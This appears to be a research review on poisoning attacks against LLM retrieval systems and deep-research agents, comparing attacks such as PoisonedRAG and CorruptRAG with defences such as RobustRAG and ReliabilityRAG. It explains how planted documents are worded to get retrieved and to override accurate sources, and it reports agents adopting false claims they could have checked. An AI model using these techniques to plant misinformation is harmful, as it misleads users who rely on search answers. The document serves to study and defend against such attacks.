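Suzgun and colleagues think search fails to catch more false premises because a chatbot takes the user's version of events as true, searches for material that fits it, and builds its answer from the results. For example, a query about the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. will bring up pages about the son, and GPT-5 cited the son's Wikipedia page in its answer.

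The errors on ordinary questions give this some support. In 71.5% of these errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant or had relied on a related source with different details. It rarely misread the right page once it had found it. If a false premise diverts the search, the answer will probably be wrong too.

However, the researchers don't report the chatbots' search queries and didn't try the altered questions with search off, so their results don't show whether search made the chatbots more or less likely to accept a false premise. The chatbots might have accepted even more false premises without search, since the stories were newer than their training data.

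Search results also can't have confirmed many of these premises, because a model had just made them up. Another question credited a 53% figure to the Heritage Foundation, when the BBC had attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A search for that figure would probably find articles that name the right organisation. A chatbot that answered 53% may have found a good page and failed to notice that it contradicted the question. In that case, a better query wouldn't help, because the problem would be how the model reads the page.

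The fact-checking experiment also suggests that a query repeating a false claim can still find the refutation, provided that someone has written one. DeVerna and colleagues searched their database using each claim as its speaker had made it, and the matching fact-check was among the top six results 98% of the time. On the open web, the search version of GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. For a newly invented detail or a product that hardly anyone has heard of, there may be no refutation to find, and the results are more likely to be pages that share the query's wording.

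Yang and colleagues advise users to state their question without the answer they favour, and an agent could word its own searches the same way. Before looking up a birth name, it could search for who had died and at what age. Comparing these neutral queries with the chatbots' usual ones would show how much of the failure comes from how they word their searches and how much from how they read the results.

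## Do extra retrieved documents dilute a planted one?

To succeed, a planted document must rank high enough to be retrieved (exposure), and the model must then accept what it says (adoption). Extra documents can reduce exposure by displacing the planted one from the results, and adoption by giving the model other information to weigh against it.

Zou, Geng and colleagues designed the PoisonedRAG attack in 2024 to overcome these two hurdles, and later researchers have used it as a standard test. Each planted text combines a passage supporting a chosen wrong answer with wording that matches the target question. One version assumes the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the part of the system that ranks documents by how well they match the question. In the other, the attacker has a copy of the retriever and can tune the wording to it.

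### More documents or more correct answers?

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks, including both versions of PoisonedRAG, on several question sets. On Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries, the two versions produced the attacker's answer 62% and 64% of the time. On the other four original question sets, the rates ranged from 65% to 91%.

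These rates are weak evidence about dilution, because the model had hardly any honest documents to read. The benchmark's retrieval score, F1, combines the share of retrieved texts that the attacker had planted with the share of planted texts that reached the model. PoisonedRAG scored 0.96 on Natural Questions, which is possible only if planted texts made up at least 92% of what the model read. The model still gave the right answer about a quarter of the time.

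The researchers then added more texts containing the correct answer to the database. In the medium-sized expansion, the retrieval score fell to about 0.5, and attack success fell to 11% and 15%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, attack success fell from about 80% to 20%. On Natural Questions, attack success fell by a larger factor than the retrieval score did, so the added texts seem to have kept some planted texts from being retrieved and made the retrieved ones less effective.

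An attack called CorruptRAG remained more effective after the expansion. Its texts describe the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information, which gives the model a reason to disregard accurate documents, however many there are. One version's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 50%, and the other's from 89% to 14%. The second version's texts were mostly not retrieved, with a retrieval score of 0.07, compared with 0.40 for the first.

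The number of retrieved documents affected attack success less than the contents of the database did. On the original Natural Questions dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks stayed highly effective regardless of how many documents the system retrieved. On the expanded sets, retrieving more documents brought in more planted texts but didn't raise attack success, because it also brought in correct answers.

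In *ReliabilityRAG*, a 2025 defence paper, Shen, Imana and colleagues put one false document at the top of a list of Google search results and had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, answer from the whole list. Lengthening the list from ten results to 50 had almost no effect on the model's accuracy under attack. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, the false document cut accuracy from 77% to 45% with ten results, and accuracy under attack was also 45% with 50. With ten and 50 results respectively, accuracy under attack was 58.6% and 59.0% on Natural Questions, and 43.4% and 42.4% on the trivia set TriviaQA. Two smaller models gained at most eight points from the extra results.

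The extra results probably helped so little because most of them didn't answer the question, and so gave no evidence against the planted document. On average, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word, depending on the question set. The planted document repeated its false claim ten times.

### Adding a second database

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, separated several of these effects by testing all 432 combinations of seven design choices. They used two question sets, three retrievers and two language models, and retrieved two, three or five documents at a time. They also compared a single poisoned database, a poisoned one alongside a clean one, and two poisoned ones. They then used a regression to estimate how much each choice changed the results on average.

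| Change | Planted text reaches the model | Its place in the ranking | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving five documents instead of two | 9.2 points more often | 0.8 places lower | Less than 4.4 points either way |
| Adding a clean second database | Less than 4 points either way | 1.7 places lower | 4.4 points lower |
| Poisoning the second database too | Less than 4 points either way | 1.6 places higher | 6.2 points higher |

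Retrieving five documents instead of two made exposure to the planted document more likely, as the theory predicts. The effect on attack success was too small to rank among the regression's five strongest factors, but this isn't good evidence that the extra documents diluted the planted one. If the model adopted the planted claim in half of the cases where it was exposed, the 9.2-point increase in exposure would add only 4.6 points of attack success. The effect is also an average across set-ups, and with weaker retrievers, retrieving more documents often did raise attack success.

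The clean database pushed the planted text down the ranking, but poisoning both databases reversed nearly all of that drop. With both poisoned, attack success was about 1.8 points higher than with a single poisoned database, so the second database now made the attack slightly more likely to succeed.

However, the second database was a copy of the first, so this setup tests redundancy rather than diversity. Copying alone can lower a planted text's rank, because every honest passage ranked above it may now appear twice. A second database from another origin might help more by supplying correct answers missing from the first, but it might also be easier to poison.

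Both database effects were small compared with the effects of model and retriever choice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer 16.9 points more often than Llama 4 Scout, which more often declined to answer. A retriever that follows links between related documents cut attack success by 14.3 points compared with one that matches keywords. Pereira and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, and its planted texts repeated the question's key terms, which probably made them easier for the keyword retriever to find.

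### One false document against one true one

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tests how an honest document affects a model's answer when the model has also received a planted one. The researchers skipped retrieval and gave the model both documents directly. They used 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health. They began with a single document at a time, using six kinds of adversarial text. The table shows the share of GPT-4.1's answers that took the correct side. The wording of the questions already leaned towards the truth.

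| What the model read | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% | 93.3% |
| A harmful document, paraphrased | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| A harmful document, rewritten in another style | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| A helpful document with its facts reversed | 39.7% | 85.5% |
| A text modelled on harmful documents about other questions | 21.0% | 71.6% |
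| A text modelled on harmful documents about the same question | 7.4% | 55.0% |
| A text written from scratch for the wrong answer | 1.7% | 31.1% |

The texts written from scratch were the most damaging, and Amirshahi and colleagues suggest this is because they lacked the clumsy wording of existing misinformation. The model did much better on COVID-19. The researchers think developers may have trained it more to resist false claims on that subject. GPT-5, which was new at the time, did no better against the texts written from scratch on general health, where 0.4% of its answers were correct.

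Adding one helpful document improved the results for every kind of adversarial text, and the order of the documents made little difference. On general health, the share of correct answers against a text written from scratch rose from 1.7% to 39.1% when the helpful document came first and 45.0% when it came second. Against texts modelled on harmful documents about the same question, it rose from 7.4% to 41.1% and 48.8% respectively, and on COVID-19 from 55% to 68% and 77%. (The paper describes those COVID-19 questions as neutral, but the 55% matches its score for questions that leaned towards the truth.)

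One true document therefore undid a good part of the damage, but far from all of it. With one document on each side, GPT-4.1 answered a little under half of the general health questions correctly, compared with 92.5% when it answered from memory with no documents.

Answers shifted quickly toward whichever side had more documents. When eight of ten passages were helpful, nearly all answers were correct, whichever adversarial text made up the other two. When eight were written from scratch to support the wrong answer, 4% of answers on general health and 25% of answers on COVID-19 were correct. The larger group always came first in these lists, which might have added to its influence, but the results with pairs suggest that order isn't the main reason. GPT-4.1 behaved roughly as if it were taking a majority vote. It could do this because all the passages addressed the question, unlike most of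 the Google results in the tests by Shen and colleagues.

A retrieval system won't necessarily return a balanced list. Amirshahi and colleagues put all the documents in one collection and used a reranker, a model that re-sorts search results by relevance, to choose ten passages. The reranker raised the share of adversarial texts from nearly four-fifths of the collection to 92% to 94% of the chosen passages, and only 17% of the answers on general health were correct. However, *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that rerankers strongly weaken earlier poisoning attacks, but that an attack designed to get past them can succeed with a single planted document.

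### Answering from each document separately

A model that reads all its documents together has no fixed rule for weighing them, so one forcefully worded document can outweigh nine others. Isolate-then-aggregate adds a rule. In its simplest form, the model answers from each document separately, abstaining if the document doesn't contain an answer, and the final answer is chosen by vote. A planted document gets only one vote, whatever it contains, and can't change how the model reads the other documents.

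*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as RobustRAG. Free-text answers are hard to count because two documents can support the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords across the separate answers, discards keywords with too little support, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. Another version averages the model's next-word probabilities across the documents. Xiang and colleagues mostly have the model choose the most likely next word, so the same documents always give the same answer. This makes it possible to prove that an attack of a given size can't change the outcome.

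The proof is easiest to see for a plain vote. Suppose the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, and an attacker replaces m of the documents with any text at all. Each answer depends on one document only, so at most m answers can change. The worst an attacker can do with one replacement is to turn a vote for the leader into a vote for the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After m replacements, the lead is still at least

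(a − b) − 2m,

so the leading answer is certain to win if

a − b > 2m.

Replacing a document on which the model had abstained shrinks the lead by only one vote. Promoting a new answer is no easier, because a new answer starts with no more votes than the runner-up.

If ten documents split 7–2, with one abstention, the winning answer leads by five votes. Replacing two documents can at worst narrow the vote to 5–4, so the answer survives any attack on two documents. Replacing three can make it 4–5, which changes the answer. An agent sees the votes only after any attack, but the same calculation works in reverse. If the agent counts 7–2 and is sure that at most two of the documents are planted, it can conclude that the same answer would have won without them.

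The guarantee is only that an attack won't change the answer. If seven honest documents repeat the same mistake, the vote preserves the mistake. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the number of planted documents, and once they form a majority, they determine the answer.

Abstentions can greatly reduce the protection. In tests on Natural Questions by Shen and colleagues, only about three in ten search results contained the answer. At that rate, a list of ten might give a vote of 3–0 with seven abstentions. That lead survives one replacement but not two. A longer list makes the answer safer only if the extra documents add votes for it.

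### Choosing documents that agree

Keywords work for short answers but lose most of the content of longer ones. ReliabilityRAG avoids this by using answers drawn from each document alone only to decide which documents to trust. The model first answers from each document separately, and the system drops the documents that yield no answer. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict. The system looks for the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them, with ties going to the set with higher-ranked documents. The model then writes its final answer from the full text of the chosen documents together.

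In an example from the paper, two of five documents are planted. Two consistent sets tie for largest, one with documents 1, 2 and 3 and the other with documents 1, 2 and 5. The system picks the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5.

If the comparisons are always right, honest documents never contradict one another, and every planted document contradicts every honest one. So a consistent set that includes a planted document can't include any honest ones. As long as fewer than half of the documents are planted, the honest ones form the largest consistent set, and the system selects them. With ten documents, this protects against up to four planted ones, the same limit as for a unanimous vote.

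Real comparisons contain errors, and false alarms between honest documents are especially harmful because they break up the honest set. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a planted document still shrinks towards zero as the list grows, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and errors are independent and rare enough. But longer lists tolerate a lower rate of false alarms, about 6% with eight honest documents and 3% with sixteen. In simulations with 5% false alarms, the method worked until about three of ten or seven of twenty documents were planted.

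The results for GPT-4o-mini show how much each method lowers performance when there is no attack and how much performance it preserves when a false document ranks first out of ten. The RealtimeQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are quality scores out of 100 assigned by GPT-4o.

| Method | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, false document first | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, false document first |
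|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all documents together | 77 | 45 | 81 | 75 |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 71 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 80 | 79 |

On RealtimeQA, both defences recovered most of the performance lost to the attack. On biographies, RobustRAG did worse without an attack than the undefended system did under attack, so the defence reduced performance more than the planted document did.

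Shen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA questions with four planted documents at the bottom of a list of ten. They had replaced the unhelpful search results with reworded copies of the helpful ones. The model answered about 52% of the questions correctly with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. Like the second database in the factorial study, the copies added votes for the honest side but no independent evidence.

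ReliabilityRAG is fairly quick. With ten documents and Mistral 7B, it took 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 for reading all the documents together, and generating the separate answers took most of the extra time. But the number of possible sets doubles with each added document, so for 50 documents the system randomly samples 20 pairs, favouring higher-ranked documents. It then gets an answer from each pair and looks for the largest consistent set of pairs.

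Sampling makes the defence depend heavily on the search engine's ranking. Shen and colleagues calculate that if planted documents carry 10% of the sampling weight, there is about a 98% chance that at least half of the 20 pairs will contain none of them. A single document at the top of the 50 carries about that much weight. Yet when they placed an injected instruction to give a wrong answer at rank 1, the selected documents included it for 61% of the RealtimeQA questions, compared with 12% at rank 25 and 0.8% at rank 50. This is probably again because many honest documents don't contain the answer. The system drops them, so the planted document, which always gives an answer, makes up a larger share of what is left.

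An attacker who knows about the defence can also try to avoid contradicting the other documents. The researchers tested planted text designed to produce an answer naming both the right and the wrong option, which the comparison model rarely flags. When the planted document was at the top of the list, it got past the defence for 72% of questions instead of 61%, but accuracy didn't fall because the final model often chose the right option from the two. They tested only one attack of this kind, and a document that matches honest sources on everything except a detail might do more damage.

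### Averaging the documents

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority over combinations of documents instead of asking the model for separate answers. The system retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 combinations of three. It represents each combination as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, so that similar combinations point in similar directions. It then finds the combination that lies closest to more than half of the others and averages the vectors of its three texts, giving more weight to those that better match the question. The model answers from this average.

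The method is guaranteed to work only when most combinations contain no planted text. Its standard setting uses eight texts, which form 56 combinations of three. One planted text appears in 21 of these, leaving a majority of 35 clean, but two planted texts leave only 20 clean. The guarantee therefore covers one planted text among eight, or two among twelve. The method can still work beyond these limits. With twenty texts, four of them planted, just under half of the combinations of three are clean, but Mistral 7B still gave the attacker's answer at most 2% of the time.

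The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits how far the averaged vector can move but doesn't directly limit how the answer can change. For Mistral 7B, the limit averaged roughly 70 to 90 degrees, depending on the attack and the questions. Vectors 90 degrees apart have zero similarity by this measure, so a limit near that size rules out very little. Tan and colleagues also assume that combinations with planted text lie some distance from the clean ones. Shen and colleagues call a similar assumption in another defence, TrustRAG, unrealistic, because attackers have a strong incentive to make planted texts resemble honest ones.

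In practice, PRA-RAG did well against the PoisonedRAG attack. On Natural Questions with one planted text in eight, Mistral 7B gave the attacker's answer 46% of the time with no defence, 9% with RobustRAG and 1% with PRA-RAG. PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was 62%, close to RobustRAG's 66%. PRA-RAG took 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. With sixteen texts, PRA-RAG's time rose to 68 seconds, or 11 if it sampled 200 combinations.

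### Questions that need several documents

All of these defences favour documents that can support an answer on their own. Suppose a user asks which of two film directors was born first, and each birth date is on a different page. A model that reads the pages together can compare the dates. If it reads them one at a time, it has to abstain or guess, and a planted page that simply names a director may get the only clear vote.

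Tan and colleagues tested PRA-RAG and RobustRAG on HotpotQA, which has many questions of this kind, again with one planted text in eight.

| Model and defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, RobustRAG | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B, PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B, no defence | 55% | 23% | 43% |
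| Vicuna 7B, RobustRAG | 44% | 31% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B, PRA-RAG | 50% | 49% | 0% |

With no attack, RobustRAG lowered Vicuna's score by 11 points but didn't lower Mistral's, so answering from each document separately doesn't always hurt as much as the example of the two directors suggests. Some HotpotQA questions may be answerable from one page or from memory. But even with RobustRAG, Mistral gave the answer from a single planted text 24% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 9% on Natural Questions, as one would expect if fewer honest documents could contribute answers to the vote.

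PRA-RAG nearly eliminated the attacker's answers on HotpotQA, but with Mistral it also gave far fewer correct answers than RobustRAG. About 60% of its answers under attack were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. It is unclear how much the attack lowered accuracy, because Tan and colleagues report the accuracy without an attack as 49% in one table and 38% in another. Which defence is better for such questions depends on whether the attacker's answer is worse for the user than a different wrong answer or no answer.

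Shen and colleagues didn't test ReliabilityRAG on a question set of this kind. Its version for long lists lets the model read two documents at a time, but the two it needs are seldom in the same sample. If the answer depends on the two highest-ranked of 50 documents, the chance that at least one of the 20 samples contains both is only about 31%. Larger samples would contain both more often, but each would also be more likely to include the planted document.

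## Does wide web search protect a research agent from false pages?

A research agent can search again and compare sources when a page looks doubtful, which a basic retrieval system can't do. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It opens some of the results, takes notes, and decides which claims to accept. Then it either plans more searches or writes its report.

According to Luo and colleagues, an attacker can introduce false content into this loop by publishing a new page, editing one that already ranks well, or getting an entry inserted into the search results. The agent plans its next searches from what it has read, so an unfamiliar term on an early page can lead it to more of the attacker's pages, even ones that would never have matched the user's question. In the finished report, a false claim may appear among dozens of correct citations, where few readers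 will check it.

### One false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four miniature internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They invented the laws, companies and events, and dropped any question that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, so that agents had to rely on what they read. Several articles supported the true answer to each of the 587 remaining questions. Each search returned ten results, and the agent could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. In half of the runs, a false article written for the question also appeared at the top of the first search's results.

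| Model | Correct, no false article | Correct, one false article ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave it as $2.5 million. The false article gave it as $8.7 million and attributed the lower figure to an early draft of the law. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. Like the CorruptRAG texts, the false article included a reason to disregard accurate sources, so its wording may have misled the models as much as its position did.

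People using the same search tool were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur present this only as a check that the questions were solvable, because it covered just 50 questions from one of the four worlds. The same person also seems to have answered each question both with and without the false article, and may have remembered the true answer from the first attempt. But memory can't explain much of the gap between people and models. Half of the attempts with the false article should have come first. Even if people were always right when they saw the false article on their second attempt, they must have been right about 86% of the time when they saw it on their first.

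The table doesn't show how often the models adopted the false claim. GPT-5 was already wrong on about a third of the questions without the false article, so some of its wrong answers under attack were probably ordinary mistakes.

### Do agents search further?

An agent that noticed a conflict between its sources could look for more evidence, but GPT-5 hardly searched more when the false article was present. It averaged 6.61 searches and page visits per question with the article and 6.45 without it. More searching also doesn't always help. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls while trying to put regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong.

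In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do better when they have to keep searching. They added one unreliable website after the five real results from an agent's first search and left all later searches clean. Their 300 test cases included misinformation, advertising and injected instructions. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, a small, old model. One version of the agent had only a search tool, while the other used a deep-research program that also reviewed what was still missing after each round of searching.

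| Agent | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool, agent may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Search tool, agent must use every search | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, agent may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, agent must use every search | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Extra searches clearly protected the agent when it had to run them. Allowing more searches did not help the agent with the simple search tool, which usually stopped after a few.

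However, the design favours wide search because the unreliable website could appear only once, so every later search added only honest pages. Wide search would probably help less against an attacker with pages in many of the results. In tests of Breadcrumbing, an attack described by Luo and colleagues, follow-up searches often diluted a single planted page, but the attack succeeded much more often with one planted entry in the results of every search.

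Deep research also helped less against false claims than against injected instructions. Switching GPT-4.1-mini from the simple search tool to the deep-research program cut the success rate of injected instructions from 79.4% to 9.4%, but cut the success rate of false claims only from 90.6% to 77.2%. These rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept only test cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the simple search tool was misled in 4.6% of trials.

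### Are newer models better at checking?

Shah and Ozgur tested nothing newer than GPT-5. Bi and colleagues ran the closest test of newer models. They mixed 770 planted pages about invented brands into 72,039 real ones and gave agents 120 shopping questions. They varied how convincing the planted pages were, from ones that just praised the brand to ones that added ratings, certificates and test reports that seemed to support one another. The table shows how often agents that had seen a fake brand then endorsed it.

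| Model | Plain praise | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% |

These rates can't be compared with those from the invented internets, because the tasks and measures of success differ. But they show that the problem didn't end with the models of 2025. Turning on reasoning helped somewhat. It lowered Kimi K3's endorsement rate across all the planted pages from 47.8% to 38.1%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2%.

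The ten models that Bi and colleagues tested averaged between 5 and 12 searches and page visits per question, but they hardly ever used them to check a suspicious brand. A check counted only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker hadn't planted. Agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they had seen a fake brand. A prompt urging caution raised the figure to 17%, but it also added 1.8 calls per question and about a quarter more text to process.

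Checking often seems to lead agents to correct themselves, but they rarely check in time. In Bi and colleagues' tests with the cautious prompt, agents treated a fake brand as a serious candidate and then checked it in only 23 runs. They dropped the brand in 17 of those. Bi and colleagues conclude instead that checking rarely leads to correction. The sample is small, and nearly half of the 23 runs involved the least convincing pages.

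### False conclusions in long reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer reports. They used a framework called MisKnow-Agent to generate a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and write documents supporting it. They then added these documents to the search results of two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with three models. They counted an agent as misled only if its report endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

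No report reached the false conclusion without the false documents. With one false document available, 54.7% of reports did. The rate rose to 61.0% with three documents and fell to 58.3% with five. In the tests by Amirshahi and colleagues, by contrast, answers moved towards whichever side had more documents. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the false conclusions here had no opposing side, so there was little evidence against the first document and further documents added little effect.

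The timing of the documents affected adoption much more than their number did. Adoption averaged 40.5% when they appeared in the first search and 44.2% when they could appear only in later searches. It reached 85.5% when they were at the end of the last search results, just before the agent wrote its report.

The low rate after early exposure is some evidence that continued research protects an agent, because the agent still had time to find better material. But it might also have lost track of the false document without rejecting it. WebThinker compresses what it reads into short notes and writes its report section by section, which gives early material more chances to drop out. After early exposure, it adopted the false conclusion 27.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow, which passes its findings to the report writer more directly. WebThinker lost this advantage after late exposure,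 with a rate of 87.7% compared with DeerFlow's 83.3%.

An agent can also avoid an error by never finding the false document. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker retrieved at least one false document in 72% of tasks and DeerFlow in 94%. Once they had retrieved one, they adopted the false conclusion at similar rates, 76% for WebThinker and 81% for DeerFlow. Most of WebThinker's advantage with this model therefore came from retrieving false documents less often.

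### Spotting a false document and still using it

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading when asked to check it. The research systems later ran on three of those five models. These three models therefore adopted conclusions from documents they had identified as misleading when checking them was their only task.

If any of the five models accepted a document as real, the researchers had it rewritten and checked again, so the final set contains only documents that all five could detect. The result therefore doesn't show that the models can detect every false document, but it does suggest that the agents often failed because they didn't check, even when they were able to. Dong and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4.1-mini. As a separate filter, it caught 44.2% of the unreliable websites and cut attack success by roughly half,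 while a reminder in the agent's own prompt had little effect.

Adoption depended partly on how reputable the source appeared. It was 61.0% for documents credited to prestigious institutions and 46.2% for those credited to obscure ones. It was also higher for documents styled as research papers than for those styled as social media posts.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, also adopted false conclusions. One false document misled it in 27% of tasks and three misled it in 54%, but adding more made little difference. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files and left the search on. Gemini didn't have to find these files and may give them more weight than a stranger's web page, so false pages on the open web may mislead it less often. However, it adopted only 8% of the false conclusions when the three documents came from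 obscure institutions.

The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow. In the first, they prompted the agent to verify every claim that affected its conclusion. In the second, another agent running on the same model checked the finished report claim by claim. The table gives the range of adoption rates across the three models.

| Defence | False conclusion adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
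| Prompt asking for verification | 37% to 57% |
| Second agent checking the report | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Using both defences worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination gave 62%, slightly worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same mixture of true and false documents as the first, so it could find a false document again and treat it as confirmation.

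### Was there a rebuttal to find?

Wide search can correct a false claim only if some page has relevant evidence. Zhu and colleagues checked each of their false conclusions by hand and accepted it as false if an authoritative source contradicted it or if a record that should have been complete didn't mention what the conclusion described. They don't report how many conclusions fell into each group.

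In one example, the false documents described a new feature of Gaussian, a program for chemistry calculations. The feature supposedly solved a problem with modelling electric fields, improved accuracy by 17.3%, and was already in use at 92% of research groups in the field. There is probably no page saying that the feature doesn't exist, because nobody had previously claimed that it did. The agent could discover that the feature is missing from the program's documentation, but only by deliberately checking. Ordinary searches would bring up many accurate pages that neither support nor contradict the claim.

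In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, pages promoting an inferior product rarely made it the agent's top pick, because honest reviews contradicted them. Another attack used the same number of pages to promote a made-up measure of quality on which the product did well. No honest page mentioned the measure, so none disputed it. The agent then ranked the product first in 16% of runs on well-covered topics and 28% of runs on thinly covered ones.

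Further searching seems to have helped this attack. In 72% of runs on well-covered topics and 88% on thinly covered ones, the agent then searched for the invented measure by name, and only the attacker's pages discussed it. When two of the models had only one round of searching on well-covered topics, the share of reports mentioning the measure fell from 95% to 65%. The product's success rate also fell, from 12.5% to 6.2%, though that difference could be due to chance.

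Agents sometimes mentioned the measure without choosing the attacker's product. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included the measure in all of its reports, but made that product its top pick in only 2.5% of runs on well-covered topics and 7.5% on thinly covered ones.

However, the existence of a rebuttal isn't enough to protect an agent. In Shah and Ozgur's invented internets, agents failed even though several articles gave the true answer. Those models were older, and the false article explained away the figure in the true ones. Luo and colleagues' promotional pages only made a rival claim, which honest pages may outweigh more easily.

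### Does search rank matter?

Zhu and colleagues found that the position of false documents in the search results hardly affected adoption. The adoption rate was 66.2% when the false documents were at the top, 65.5% when they stayed where their relevance put them, and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. It varied by no more than six percentage points for any combination of system and model. Shah and Ozgur, by contrast, suggest that agents rely too much on the first search result, treating its position as a sign of quality.

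The measurements don't conflict. Shah and Ozgur compared a false article in first place with no false article, and didn't test the same article further down the list. Their experiment shows that one false article in first place is enough to mislead an agent, but they say it is only a hypothesis that the article's position explains its effect.

Position in the search results may also matter less for DeerFlow than for the agents in the invented internets. Those agents saw only titles, short excerpts and website names, and had to choose which articles to open. An agent that opens the first result and then stops, as GPT-4o did in the example, will never read a false article in tenth place. DeerFlow keeps the documents it retrieves among its findings and passes them to the model that writes the report, so a document at the bottom of the list has a better chance of being read. The lack of rebuttals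 may matter too, because a false article's position makes little difference if no other result disputes its conclusion.

The results from SafeSearch fit this explanation. Dong and colleagues always put the unreliable website last, and it still misled most of the models they tested. Their search tool gave the model the text of every result, so the model didn't have to choose what to open. Amirshahi and colleagues also gave a model full documents, and found that it made little difference whether the true or the false one came first.

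A page's position in the search results therefore probably affects whether an agent sees it more than whether the agent adopts its claims. One could test this by moving the same false article down the list in one of the invented internets and recording whether agents opened it. Even if position has less effect on adoption, ranking well still matters to an attacker, because agents usually don't see pages outside the first ten or so results.

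### Varied searches, same few pages

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that an agent can send out dozens of different queries and still get a narrow range of results. The Cornell Tech researchers tested three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions. The questions covered 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling an internet contract.

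Sites where users post their own content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of what the systems retrieved. More than half of these pages came from Reddit. For every system, at least 10 of the 11 topics included a user-posted page that the system retrieved for two or more questions. STORM retrieved 163 of these recurring pages. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

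Some of this overlap is expected, because many of the questions on a topic were rewordings of one another. The researchers also chose topics where people often want advice from other users. On weight-loss supplements, hardly any such pages recurred, probably because most results came from health authorities and other official sources. But the overlap still undermines the idea that many queries provide many independent sources. A second agent may not help much either. STORM and Co-STORM used the same search engine, and 37 of the recurring pages were common to both.

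The researchers then simulated an attack by intercepting the search results and adding about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the excerpt of one frequently retrieved page. They changed nothing on the real web. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Pages retrieved per question | Altered page reached the agent | Invented name in report, all runs | Invented name in report, once the page reached the agent |
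|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

STORM, which read most widely, came across the altered page most often and repeated the invented name most often. Reading more pages didn't noticeably lower its adoption rate, which was close to Co-STORM's and higher than OmniThink's. This compares only three systems, and they differ in other ways. For example, OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which may have filtered out some of the planted text. Still, the results are what one would expect if wider search raised exposure and left the adoption rate about the same.

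The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38% to 51%, but that range covers only runs in which the altered page reached the agent. Across all runs, the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports.

Planted text still influenced reports when much more honest text surrounded it. In another test, the researchers altered three pages per topic and gave the systems whole Reddit threads instead of short excerpts. The planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of what the systems retrieved, but the invented name appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which an altered page had reached the agent. In a thread about restaurants, the other comments offer no evidence that a particular restaurant is invented.

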